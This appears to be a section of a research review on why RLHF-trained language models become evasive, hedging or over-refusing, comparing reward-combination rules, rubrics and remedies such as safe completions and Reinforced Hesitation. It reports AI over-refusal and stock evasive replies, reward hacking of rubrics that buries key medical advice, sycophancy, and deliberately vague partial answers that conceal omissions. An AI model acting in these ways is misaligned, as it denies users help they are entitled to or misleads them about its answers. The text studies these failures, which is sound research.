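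The test with secretly omitted opinions could help distinguish fair summaries from evasive ones. A researcher could ask a model to summarise a dispute twice, once using both sides' arguments and once with one side's removed, and have that side's supporters rate each summary. If they rated the two equally, the full summary probably did little to represent their views.

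## Evasiveness and over-refusal that arise without conflict-averse rules

Language models trained on human feedback were already giving evasive answers in 2022, a year before Coste and colleagues tested the per-answer minimum in RLHF. The training data, the instructions to raters and the filters added to a finished model can all cause evasion or over-refusal, whatever rule combines the rewards. An ordinary weighted sum of rewards can also favor answers that miss the question.

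### A single reward model that favoured refusals

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers collected two kinds of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training treated as the worse reply. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers trained one reward model on both kinds, so there were no separate scores to combine and no rule that penalised disagreement.

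Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A model can probably score very well on a provocative prompt just by recognising it and replying "I can't answer that", while being helpful takes much more skill. Consistent with this explanation, the assistant's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the comparison data while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range.

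The data collection method made the problem worse because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply. The data therefore contained few examples of a good reply to a hostile user after the first turn. The assistant learned what to avoid, but not how to explain why a request was harmful or talk the user out of it, a skill the researchers call "hostage negotiation".

Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons may first identify the kind of prompt and then score the reply accordingly, in which case it wouldn't weigh helpfulness against harm on every prompt. Reward models they trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. If the suggestion is right, refusals win on provocative prompts because harmlessness is the only objective that counts there. They would also win on a harmless prompt that the reward model mistook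 for a provocative one. In the three-answer example, by contrast, the middle answer wins because it is a compromise between two objectives.

The same kind of reward model did not always favour non-answers. In one test about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a confident explanation with subtle errors to a reply that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. It could therefore encourage refusals on sensitive topics while discouraging honest admissions of ignorance on ordinary ones.

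ChatGPT had similar faults. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) lists refusals, self-doubt and hedging among them, and attributes these faults to reward models that overvalue phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings.

### Different feedback, same way of combining it

Anthropic's next attempt is the best early evidence that feedback matters more than the aggregation rule. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the earlier evasiveness to their instructions, which asked crowdworkers to judge only harm. An evasive reply is completely harmless, so workers tended to favor it. Bai and colleagues add that asking workers to pick the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

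The researchers still used human judgements for the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, but had a language model make all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. For each one, the model received one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Some principles discouraged overreacting to the user or sounding accusatory. As before, the researchers pooled all the comparisons to train one reward model.

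The researchers describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". It still declined harmful requests, but explained its objections. The method of combining helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed, so it can't explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show which other change was responsible, because the researchers also started reinforcement learning from a different model that they had already trained on revised, rarely evasive replies. They give sample replies but don't report how often the assistant was evasive.

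When trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh or went back to stock answers, adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles seemed to help.

The instructions given to evaluators also matter. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness rating of the older type of assistant fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Its lead in harmlessness over an assistant trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues believe the new instruction explains the smaller lead, although they had also hired different crowdworkers.

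Instructions to a judge model can also favour hedging. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for judging whether a reply is harmful, which asks, among other things, whether the reply gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". A judge given this prompt might mark down a reply that states the correct dose of a medicine, but accept the same reply with a caveat. A developer who used such judgements as a reward could train a model to hedge even with only one scorer.

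### Non-answers under a weighted sum

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages, with equal weights on correctness and citation quality. In one case, the passages contained the correct answer, "Rob Davies", but the model evaded the question, in the sense used here, by writing a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry and citing the relevant document.

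If the reply scores 0 for correctness and 1 for citation, an equal-weight average gives it 0.5, the same score as a correct answer with no citation. The per-answer minimum would give the reply 0. The table shows scores out of 100 on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations.

| Training | Llama, correctness | Llama, citation | Qwen, correctness | Qwen, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
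| None | 21.67 | 38.87 | 22.17 | 38.99 |
| Equal weights | 14.83 | 71.71 | 18.00 | 44.62 |
| More weight on the lower-scoring reward | 49.67 | 70.14 | 21.17 | 60.54 |
| Yuan and colleagues' changing weights | 65.33 | 76.98 | 23.50 | 59.51 |

With equal weights, both models cited better but gave fewer correct answers than before training. The third method shifts weight towards the reward with the lower average, much like a worst-off-group objective. It gave more correct answers than equal weights did, so here protecting the weaker objective discouraged non-answers. The size of the gains is less certain, because the table comes from single training runs and 200 test questions, and Llama's large improvement did not recur with Qwen. On a second set of questions, equal weights improved both correctness and citation for both models.

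*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives more detailed evidence from medical advice. It examines training on rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model uses to score an answer. Each item usually passes or fails, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. If the weights are equal, a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to the reward as the correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, even though the reminder is much easier to produce.

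The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in this way. Its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which the researchers call appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that a referral to medical care not be buried in text.

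Edits to the untrained model's answers showed the same incentive. Across 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. With pass-or-fail criteria, this is the same as taking the lowest score in each group and then summing across groups. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and an answer passes two of them with independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Improving the third then earns only 30% of what it would earn under the plain sum ($3\times0.5\times0.2$). If the answer always passes the other two, the improvement earns three times as much as under the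 plain sum. Meeting an easy extra criterion therefore earns little unless the answer is likely to meet the others in its group.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
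| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten criteria in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing only the aggregation recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers or changing the weights recovered almost none. Grouping the criteria made the rule more like a minimum and also improved the answers, which is evidence against the general suspicion about conflict-averse rules. But strictness wasn't essential, since a single overall judgement of the checklist did at least as well as strict groups, and allowing partial credit within the rewritten groups made almost no difference. The improvement seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

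The three-answer example predicts the opposite effect because its middle answer gets partial credit from both reward models. Pass-or-fail criteria, like the mathematics checker discussed earlier, give no partial credit. Taking the minimum over specific checks should therefore be less likely to train vague answers than taking the minimum over reward models that overrate vague text.

The trained model often included the key advice in its medical answers but buried it. The researchers did not measure hedging or refusal, and these answers are not a clear case of either. Appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general conversation, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The effect of a weighted sum depends heavily on what the criteria reward.

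Rubrics can also produce over-refusal. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe "criterion bleeding", where a model satisfies one criterion at the expense of another. Their example is a model that maximises safety by refusing valid requests.

### Measuring refusal, hedging and evasion separately

XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe requests that Tanwar and Atanasova used, is an early test of over-refusal. Researchers wrote it by hand in 2023. OR-Bench, from 2024, applies the idea to tens of thousands of requests generated by language models. The unsafe requests are essential because a model that answered everything would never over-refuse. But a low refusal rate doesn't rule out evasion, since a fluent reply that avoids the question may not count as a refusal.

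Developers now run similar tests on their own models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a safety report on a new release, described "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage rules, user wellbeing, and bias. Another Anthropic system card lists the company's test of harmless requests separately from its test of political even-handedness.

The political test is especially useful here because it separates refusing from acknowledging other views. Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and later that year it published an automated version with thousands of prompts. Each pair of prompts asks about one topic from opposite sides. *eWeek's *Anthropic**, an article on the method, gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and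 then that it weakens it. A grader model makes three judgements:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Whether both replies are equally detailed and engaged |
| Opposing perspectives | Whether a reply acknowledges counterarguments, with words such as "however" |
| Refusals | Whether the model engages with the request |

If a new aggregation rule raised the second measure but not the third, the model would be qualifying its answers more without refusing more. As with the group statements, that would not necessarily be a fault. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

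All three measures can still miss evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared two graders on 250 prompts. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed although one reply only appeared helpful and neutral and didn't engage with the request. The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the grader notices that a polite reply doesn't answer the request.

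The reported percentages can also hide small changes. Anthropic converts each grader's probability into a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. If the grader gave every reply a 40% chance of presenting opposing views, the reported rate would be 0%. If a change in training raised that chance to 60%, the rate would jump to 100%. A researcher comparing aggregation rules should look at the probabilities as well.

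### Filters and undisclosed training

A deployed product can refuse requests that its language model would answer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for the two products, explains that both use the same model but Fable adds classifiers, separate filters that screen requests. If Fable blocks a harmless question that Mythos answers, the cause is the filter, not the reward used in training.

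Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless or borderline uses because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. It says the filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. For Fable 5, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to the less capable Opus 4.8. The share of sessions that did fall back is not an over-refusal rate, because it includes dangerous requests that the filters were right to stop, and a reply from Opus 4.8 may still be useful.

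Developers also disclose too little about training for outsiders to trace a model's caution to the way its reward models were combined. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic has published some of the character traits it uses to train Claude to be even-handed, so some balanced or qualified answers may be intentional.

Several Chinese developers disclose more about their criteria. According to Shan and Shao's survey, the GLM-5 report lists criteria for conversation and role-play that include creativity, coherence and following instructions. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data and a reward model for tasks that are hard to check. The survey also mentions Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but finds that such practices are often only partly documented.

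A list of criteria isn't enough to identify the rule for combining them. A developer could add the scores, take the lowest, or have a judge model form one overall impression. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that this choice can change the answers even when the criteria stay the same. Without knowing which rule the developer used, nobody can attribute a deployed model's hedging, or lack of it, to a conflict-averse rule.

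### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Lambert and Calandra argue that researchers need to isolate the parts of RLHF, because otherwise they can't separate the effects of the reward model, the training and the evaluation. Besides meeting the conditions in the opening hypothesis, every run should start from the same model and use the same mix of prompts. Bai and colleagues partly corrected their assistant's overcaution just by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, so a change in the mix could be mistaken for an effect of the rule for combining reward models.

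The weighted sum should have sensible weights, since poor ones could cause over-refusal by themselves. An experiment with very small reward models could also exaggerate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten while training reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model but only 1.5% for their largest.

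Matching the policies at several KL divergences, with several training runs for each rule, would give a more reliable result than matching them at only one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty of 0.04 kept both the model trained with the weighted sum and the one trained with the rewritten groups close to the untrained model. A researcher who tested only that setting might conclude that the rule made no difference, when in fact neither model had learned much.

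Answer length needs a separate check because longer replies have room for more useful details and more caveats. When the rubric researchers limited both models to 2,048 tokens, the rewritten groups still won 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

The evaluator should differ from the model that supplied the reward. After training on the weighted sum, a judge from the training judge's family passed answers that an outside judge failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training. The evaluator's instructions should also state whether an evasive reply counts as a good one. Researchers should test the trained models without deployment filters and count refusals, hedges, evasions and missing details separately.

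## Methods that reduce evasiveness, and what they cost

Most published remedies for evasiveness change what the scorers reward but keep the same rule for combining the scores. One of them uses a rule that favours the middle answer in the three-answer example.

### Rewarding help within safety limits

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge whether a request was safe and then either answer fully or refuse. The result could depend heavily on wording. For example, the reasoning model o3 answered in full when a user asked for the electrical details of setting off a firework charge from a distance, but replied only that it couldn't help when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

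Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. It judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it fully follows OpenAI's content policy and 0 means a severe violation. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

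$$r=h\cdot s.$$

This rule is conflict-averse. In the three-answer example, it gives compliance and refusal a score of 0 and the middle answer $a^2$, so the middle answer scores highest whenever $a$ is above 0, as it does under the per-answer minimum.

OpenAI's definitions of the two scores should prevent this. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing and useful alternatives. If such a refusal scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.5, and the middle answer needs an $a$ above 0.71 to beat it. The safety score also stops rising once an answer follows the policy, so extra caution adds no reward. Suppose two answers about household cleaners are both fully safe, but a specific one scores 0.8 for helpfulness and a vague one 0.2. Their rewards differ by 0.6 under the product but only 0.3 under an equal-weight sum. With $\beta=0.2$, training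 multiplies the specific answer's odds relative to the vague one by about 20 under the product and 4.5 under the sum.

That advantage disappears if the helpfulness model overrates vague text, as many reward models do. The product can also favour a less detailed answer when the more detailed one is only partly safe. For example, if the more detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and the less detailed one scores 0.6 and 0.9, their equal-weight sums are the same, but the less detailed answer has the higher product (0.54 versus 0.5).

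### More help, and a dispute about harm

The researchers trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many other ways as well. For 2,000 prompts about illegal or harmful activities, three to five people judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
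|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe completions, same setup | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

A judge model also graded answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe completions raised helpfulness slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. A flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain on malicious requests may come from better refusals. The new version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor.

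On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe, and safe completions raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are evidence that a model can train on a conflict-averse reward without becoming less helpful. They don't show that multiplying the rewards works better than taking a weighted sum, because the researchers compared it with refusal training and did not count hedges or missing details.

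The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies and was more likely to continue risky conversations. The group claims that safe completions prevent unsafe answers less effectively than refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

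This test compares two products, so it can't show that the new reward caused the difference. But the explanation is plausible, because rewarding constructive alternatives favours continuing an exchange that a refusal would have ended. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that 65–80% fewer responses in such conversations now fall short of the behaviour it wants. That figure is based on OpenAI's own standard, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

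### Is a partial answer evasive?

A safe completion often leaves something out. OpenAI acknowledges that this training makes its models "more conservative about potentially unsafe content even when they do comply". The omission may be justified, but a user who doesn't know about it can mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of reply, which they call partial compliance. They define it as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that the model is refusing, so it is evasive by design. They showed 480 people in the US five kinds of reply and asked them to imagine either a harmless or a malicious reason for each request. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants liked full compliance best, even when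 imagining a malicious reason, so their approval is weak evidence that a reply was safe.

Reward models' rankings often differed from the participants'. Zheng and colleagues tested five open reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance below every kind of open refusal. This is some evidence against the earlier inference that a helpfulness model and a safety model would both give a bland answer an acceptable score. However, the researchers also found that when a request looked harmless and the user had a harmless motive, the reward models tended to score full and partial compliance higher. When the researchers added a malicious motive, refusals scored higher. The value of $a$ for the same answer may therefore depend on how suspicious the request looks.

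An answer can withhold details without being evasive if it admits what it is withholding. When a user sent GPT-5 the firework question, it openly declined to give exact figures, then recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet and offered a circuit template without numbers. But OpenAI's training doesn't clearly require such openness. The paper describes three kinds of reply, and calls for a brief reason when the model refuses but only for high-level guidance when it gives a partial answer. A fairer test of evasiveness would check whether users can tell that the model has left something out.

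*ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously adjusts the model's internal activity as the model writes, so that refusals come with an explanation and alternatives, but doesn't change when the model refuses. This avoids hidden omissions, but a user whose harmless request is wrongly refused still doesn't get an answer.

### Rubrics that penalise vague or buried answers

Developers can also include clarity in the criteria for judging answers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this for Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that one copy of K2 wrote answers and another compared them in pairs, using written rubrics. Moonshot had first used a mix of public and in-house preference data to train K2 to judge answers. According to DigitalOcean, the core rubric covered clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, while other rules discouraged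 justifying the answer or opening with praise.

A vague reply should lose such a comparison on clarity, but a reply that is rightly unsure might lose too. Suppose a user asks whether "the tablets" are safe with alcohol and doesn't name them. A good reply would say that it depends on the medicine and ask which one. A confident "no" is clearer and more direct, so the rubric could favour it. K2 also judges its own work, so it may overlook the same faults when judging as when writing. Moonshot used other rewards too, for mathematics, coding, factual faithfulness and safety, so K2's style can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

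The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* penalise bad answers more precisely. Each group of criteria ends with a failure clause, which cancels the credit for the whole group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to an untrained model's answers. This raised the reward by 0.3 points under the plain weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 points with failure clauses. A larger, 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 for appropriateness when trained with the new rubrics, compared with 29.5 when trained with the weighted sum.

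The drawbacks were modest. A language model has to rewrite every rubric once before training, and the smaller model scored 0.8 and 1.8 points lower on two science tests than it did with the weighted sum. Training only on good example answers, without reinforcement learning, also avoided the fall in appropriateness, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 5.7 points on medical exam questions and 5.1 points on hard science questions.

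### A reward term against hedging

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, penalised hedging as part of an attempt to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to change its position to suit the user. They paired each question with two sets of evidence that supported opposite answers. The user then pushed one of the answers, posing as anyone from a student to a Nobel laureate. The reward encouraged the model to answer as it would from the same evidence without the pressure.

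The total reward is a weighted sum of up to five terms. Four of them reward resisting pressure, following the evidence, taking the position that the evidence supports and, for mathematics and physics, being correct. The researchers realised that a vague, agreeable reply could still do moderately well on several of these, so they added a penalty for a reply $y$:

$$R_g(y)=\mathbb{1}[\text{hedge}(y)]+p_{\text{entail}}(o,y).$$

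The first part is 1 if a detector finds hedging phrases and 0 otherwise. The second estimates how much the reply agrees with the user's opinion $o$.

Without this penalty, the average value of $R_g$ on test replies rose from 0 to 0.287, while the other measures barely changed. Most of the rise probably came from hedging, because replies that always agreed with the user scored only 0.0083 on this measure in a separate check. If agreement contributed almost nothing, about 29% of the replies contained a hedge. However, the detector matches particular phrases, so a model could avoid them and remain just as noncommittal.

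Training also cut the rate of sycophantic replies by 15 to 17 points in all five models on a test where users suggest a wrong answer, which the training data did not include. The hedging and agreement score on opinion questions fell from 0.209 to 0.083 for one DeepSeek model and from 0.181 to 0.091 for Qwen3. The results for Llama 3.1 are less reliable, because the paper prints the same four scores for factual and opinion questions after training. This matters for the experiment that removed the penalty, because it used Llama 3.1.

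Some kinds of sycophancy didn't improve, including accepting a user's misleading framing of a question. When users described a strong emotional investment in an opinion, the model kept its position slightly less often after training. Mohsin and colleagues also warn that the model's directness can override appropriate humility.

The training data may teach a model to argue for whichever side appears in the prompt. In one example, the model has to say whether governments should introduce a universal basic income, using evidence from only one side. The researchers label the reply "Both positions have validity and the evidence is mixed" as sycophantic because it ignores the evidence supplied. The same reply could be a fair summary for someone who asks about basic income without supplying any evidence.

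An early run with a weighted sum also produced short hedges, with replies shrinking to fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. The training method scores several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so if every reply is an equally weak hedge, none beats the average and learning stops. This explains why the model kept hedging, but not why it started. To prevent this failure, the researchers first trained the model on direct answers, used a strong KL penalty and gave no reward to replies of fewer than 60 words. Anyone comparing combining rules should check for this failure, which can occur without a minimum or a disagreement penalty.

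### Paying for an honest "I don't know"

The opposite approach is to reward a model for admitting uncertainty when it has good reason to. Standard training on problems with checkable answers gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) changes this with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer.

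If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$p-\lambda(1-p).$$

This is above 0 only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 83% with a penalty of 5, 91% with 10 and 99% with 100.

Telling a model about the penalty isn't enough. Mohamadi and colleagues asked 11 leading models questions from three benchmarks and told them the penalty, which was as high as 100. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Training worked much better. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems.

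| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Adding a penalty of 1 prevents about five wrong answers for every correct answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven correct answers for every further error it prevents. The higher penalty is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but it would be a poor choice for homework help.

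On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 1 reduced its errors from about 15% to below 2%. It declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, so it mostly declined when that was warranted. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle, probably because it was rarely 95% sure of any answer early in training, and once all its sampled replies were "I don't know", they all earned the same reward and it had nothing to learn from. With a penalty of 10, the model nearly did the same, declining 97% of the easier puzzles at about step 80, but by step 300 it declined only 10% of them.

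Developers can recover some of the lost answers by passing a declined question to a less cautious model. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models answered 90% correctly and needed only 1.58 attempts per question on average. But the error rate rose to 10%, nearly as high as for the model trained without a penalty. With that model left out, the chain got 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong, a slightly higher error rate than that of the model with a penalty of 1 alone. The developer also has to train a separate model for each penalty. When a single model was given the penalty in its prompt, the share of questions it declined changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

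Reinforced Hesitation depends on being able to check the answer. A noncommittal reply to a mathematics problem is neither correct nor an honest "I don't know", so it receives a penalty. The method can therefore both discourage evasion and reward warranted doubt. For open questions, a judge has to decide what counts as wrong, and a judge that looks only for errors would favour vague answers, as the factuality rewards did for news summaries. The method would then need a separate score for how informative an answer is. Mohamadi and colleagues leave extending the method to answers that can't be checked exactly for future work, and suggest penalising a model for declining questions unnecessarily.

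### Writing the norm down

A scorer can reward directness only if its instructions allow direct answers. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity when it introduced safe completions. The old policy required the model to refuse requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not instructions for stealing a car. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

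Researchers include the policy in the prompt when a model generates example answers, then train on those answers with the policy removed from the prompt. Reward models also use the policy to score answers for safety. OpenAI has used the first method, which it calls deliberative alignment, with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave.

The safe-completions paper doesn't test the new wording separately from the new reward, so it can't show how much a written norm achieves by itself. The best evidence on that question is still Anthropic's early assistant, whose stock replies seemed to become less common when the researchers rewrote its principles. A more permissive norm can also allow harmful answers that a blanket refusal would have stopped, if it is wrong about which answers are safe.

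### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Protection against reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | Possible harmful compliance; omissions that users may not notice | Keeps a veto for detected harm, but a flawed helpfulness score can still mislead training |
| Clarity rubrics judged by the model itself | Overconfident answers to ambiguous questions | Weak where writer and judge share errors |
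| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Rewriting every rubric; small losses in science | Stronger than a weighted sum |
| Reward term against hedging | One side's view may prevail; extra training data | Weak against noncommittal answers that avoid the listed phrases |
| Reinforced Hesitation | Lost correct answers; one model for each penalty | Strong where an exact check exists |
| More permissive written policy | Harmful compliance if the line is wrong | Depends on how well the scorers apply it |

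The lenient gradient method described earlier gives up more protection than any of these, because a large gain in helpfulness can nearly cancel the effect of a low safety score. Steeper penalties for low safety scores keep that effect strong, but they don't stop a policy from exploiting a safety model that overrates refusals.

Rubrics can also be gamed, which Shan and Shao describe as overfitting to one fixed list of criteria. A developer could generate several lists for the same prompt and average the scores, so that a trick that satisfies only one list would raise the overall score less. This would require more calls to the judge.

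Safe completions could use a similar safeguard. Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score stops high helpfulness from outweighing a severe safety violation, but it doesn't address errors in the helpfulness score. A developer could train several helpfulness models and average their scores before multiplying by safety, since averaging usually did at least as well as taking the minimum in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The additional models would make training more expensive and wouldn't correct errors they all shared.
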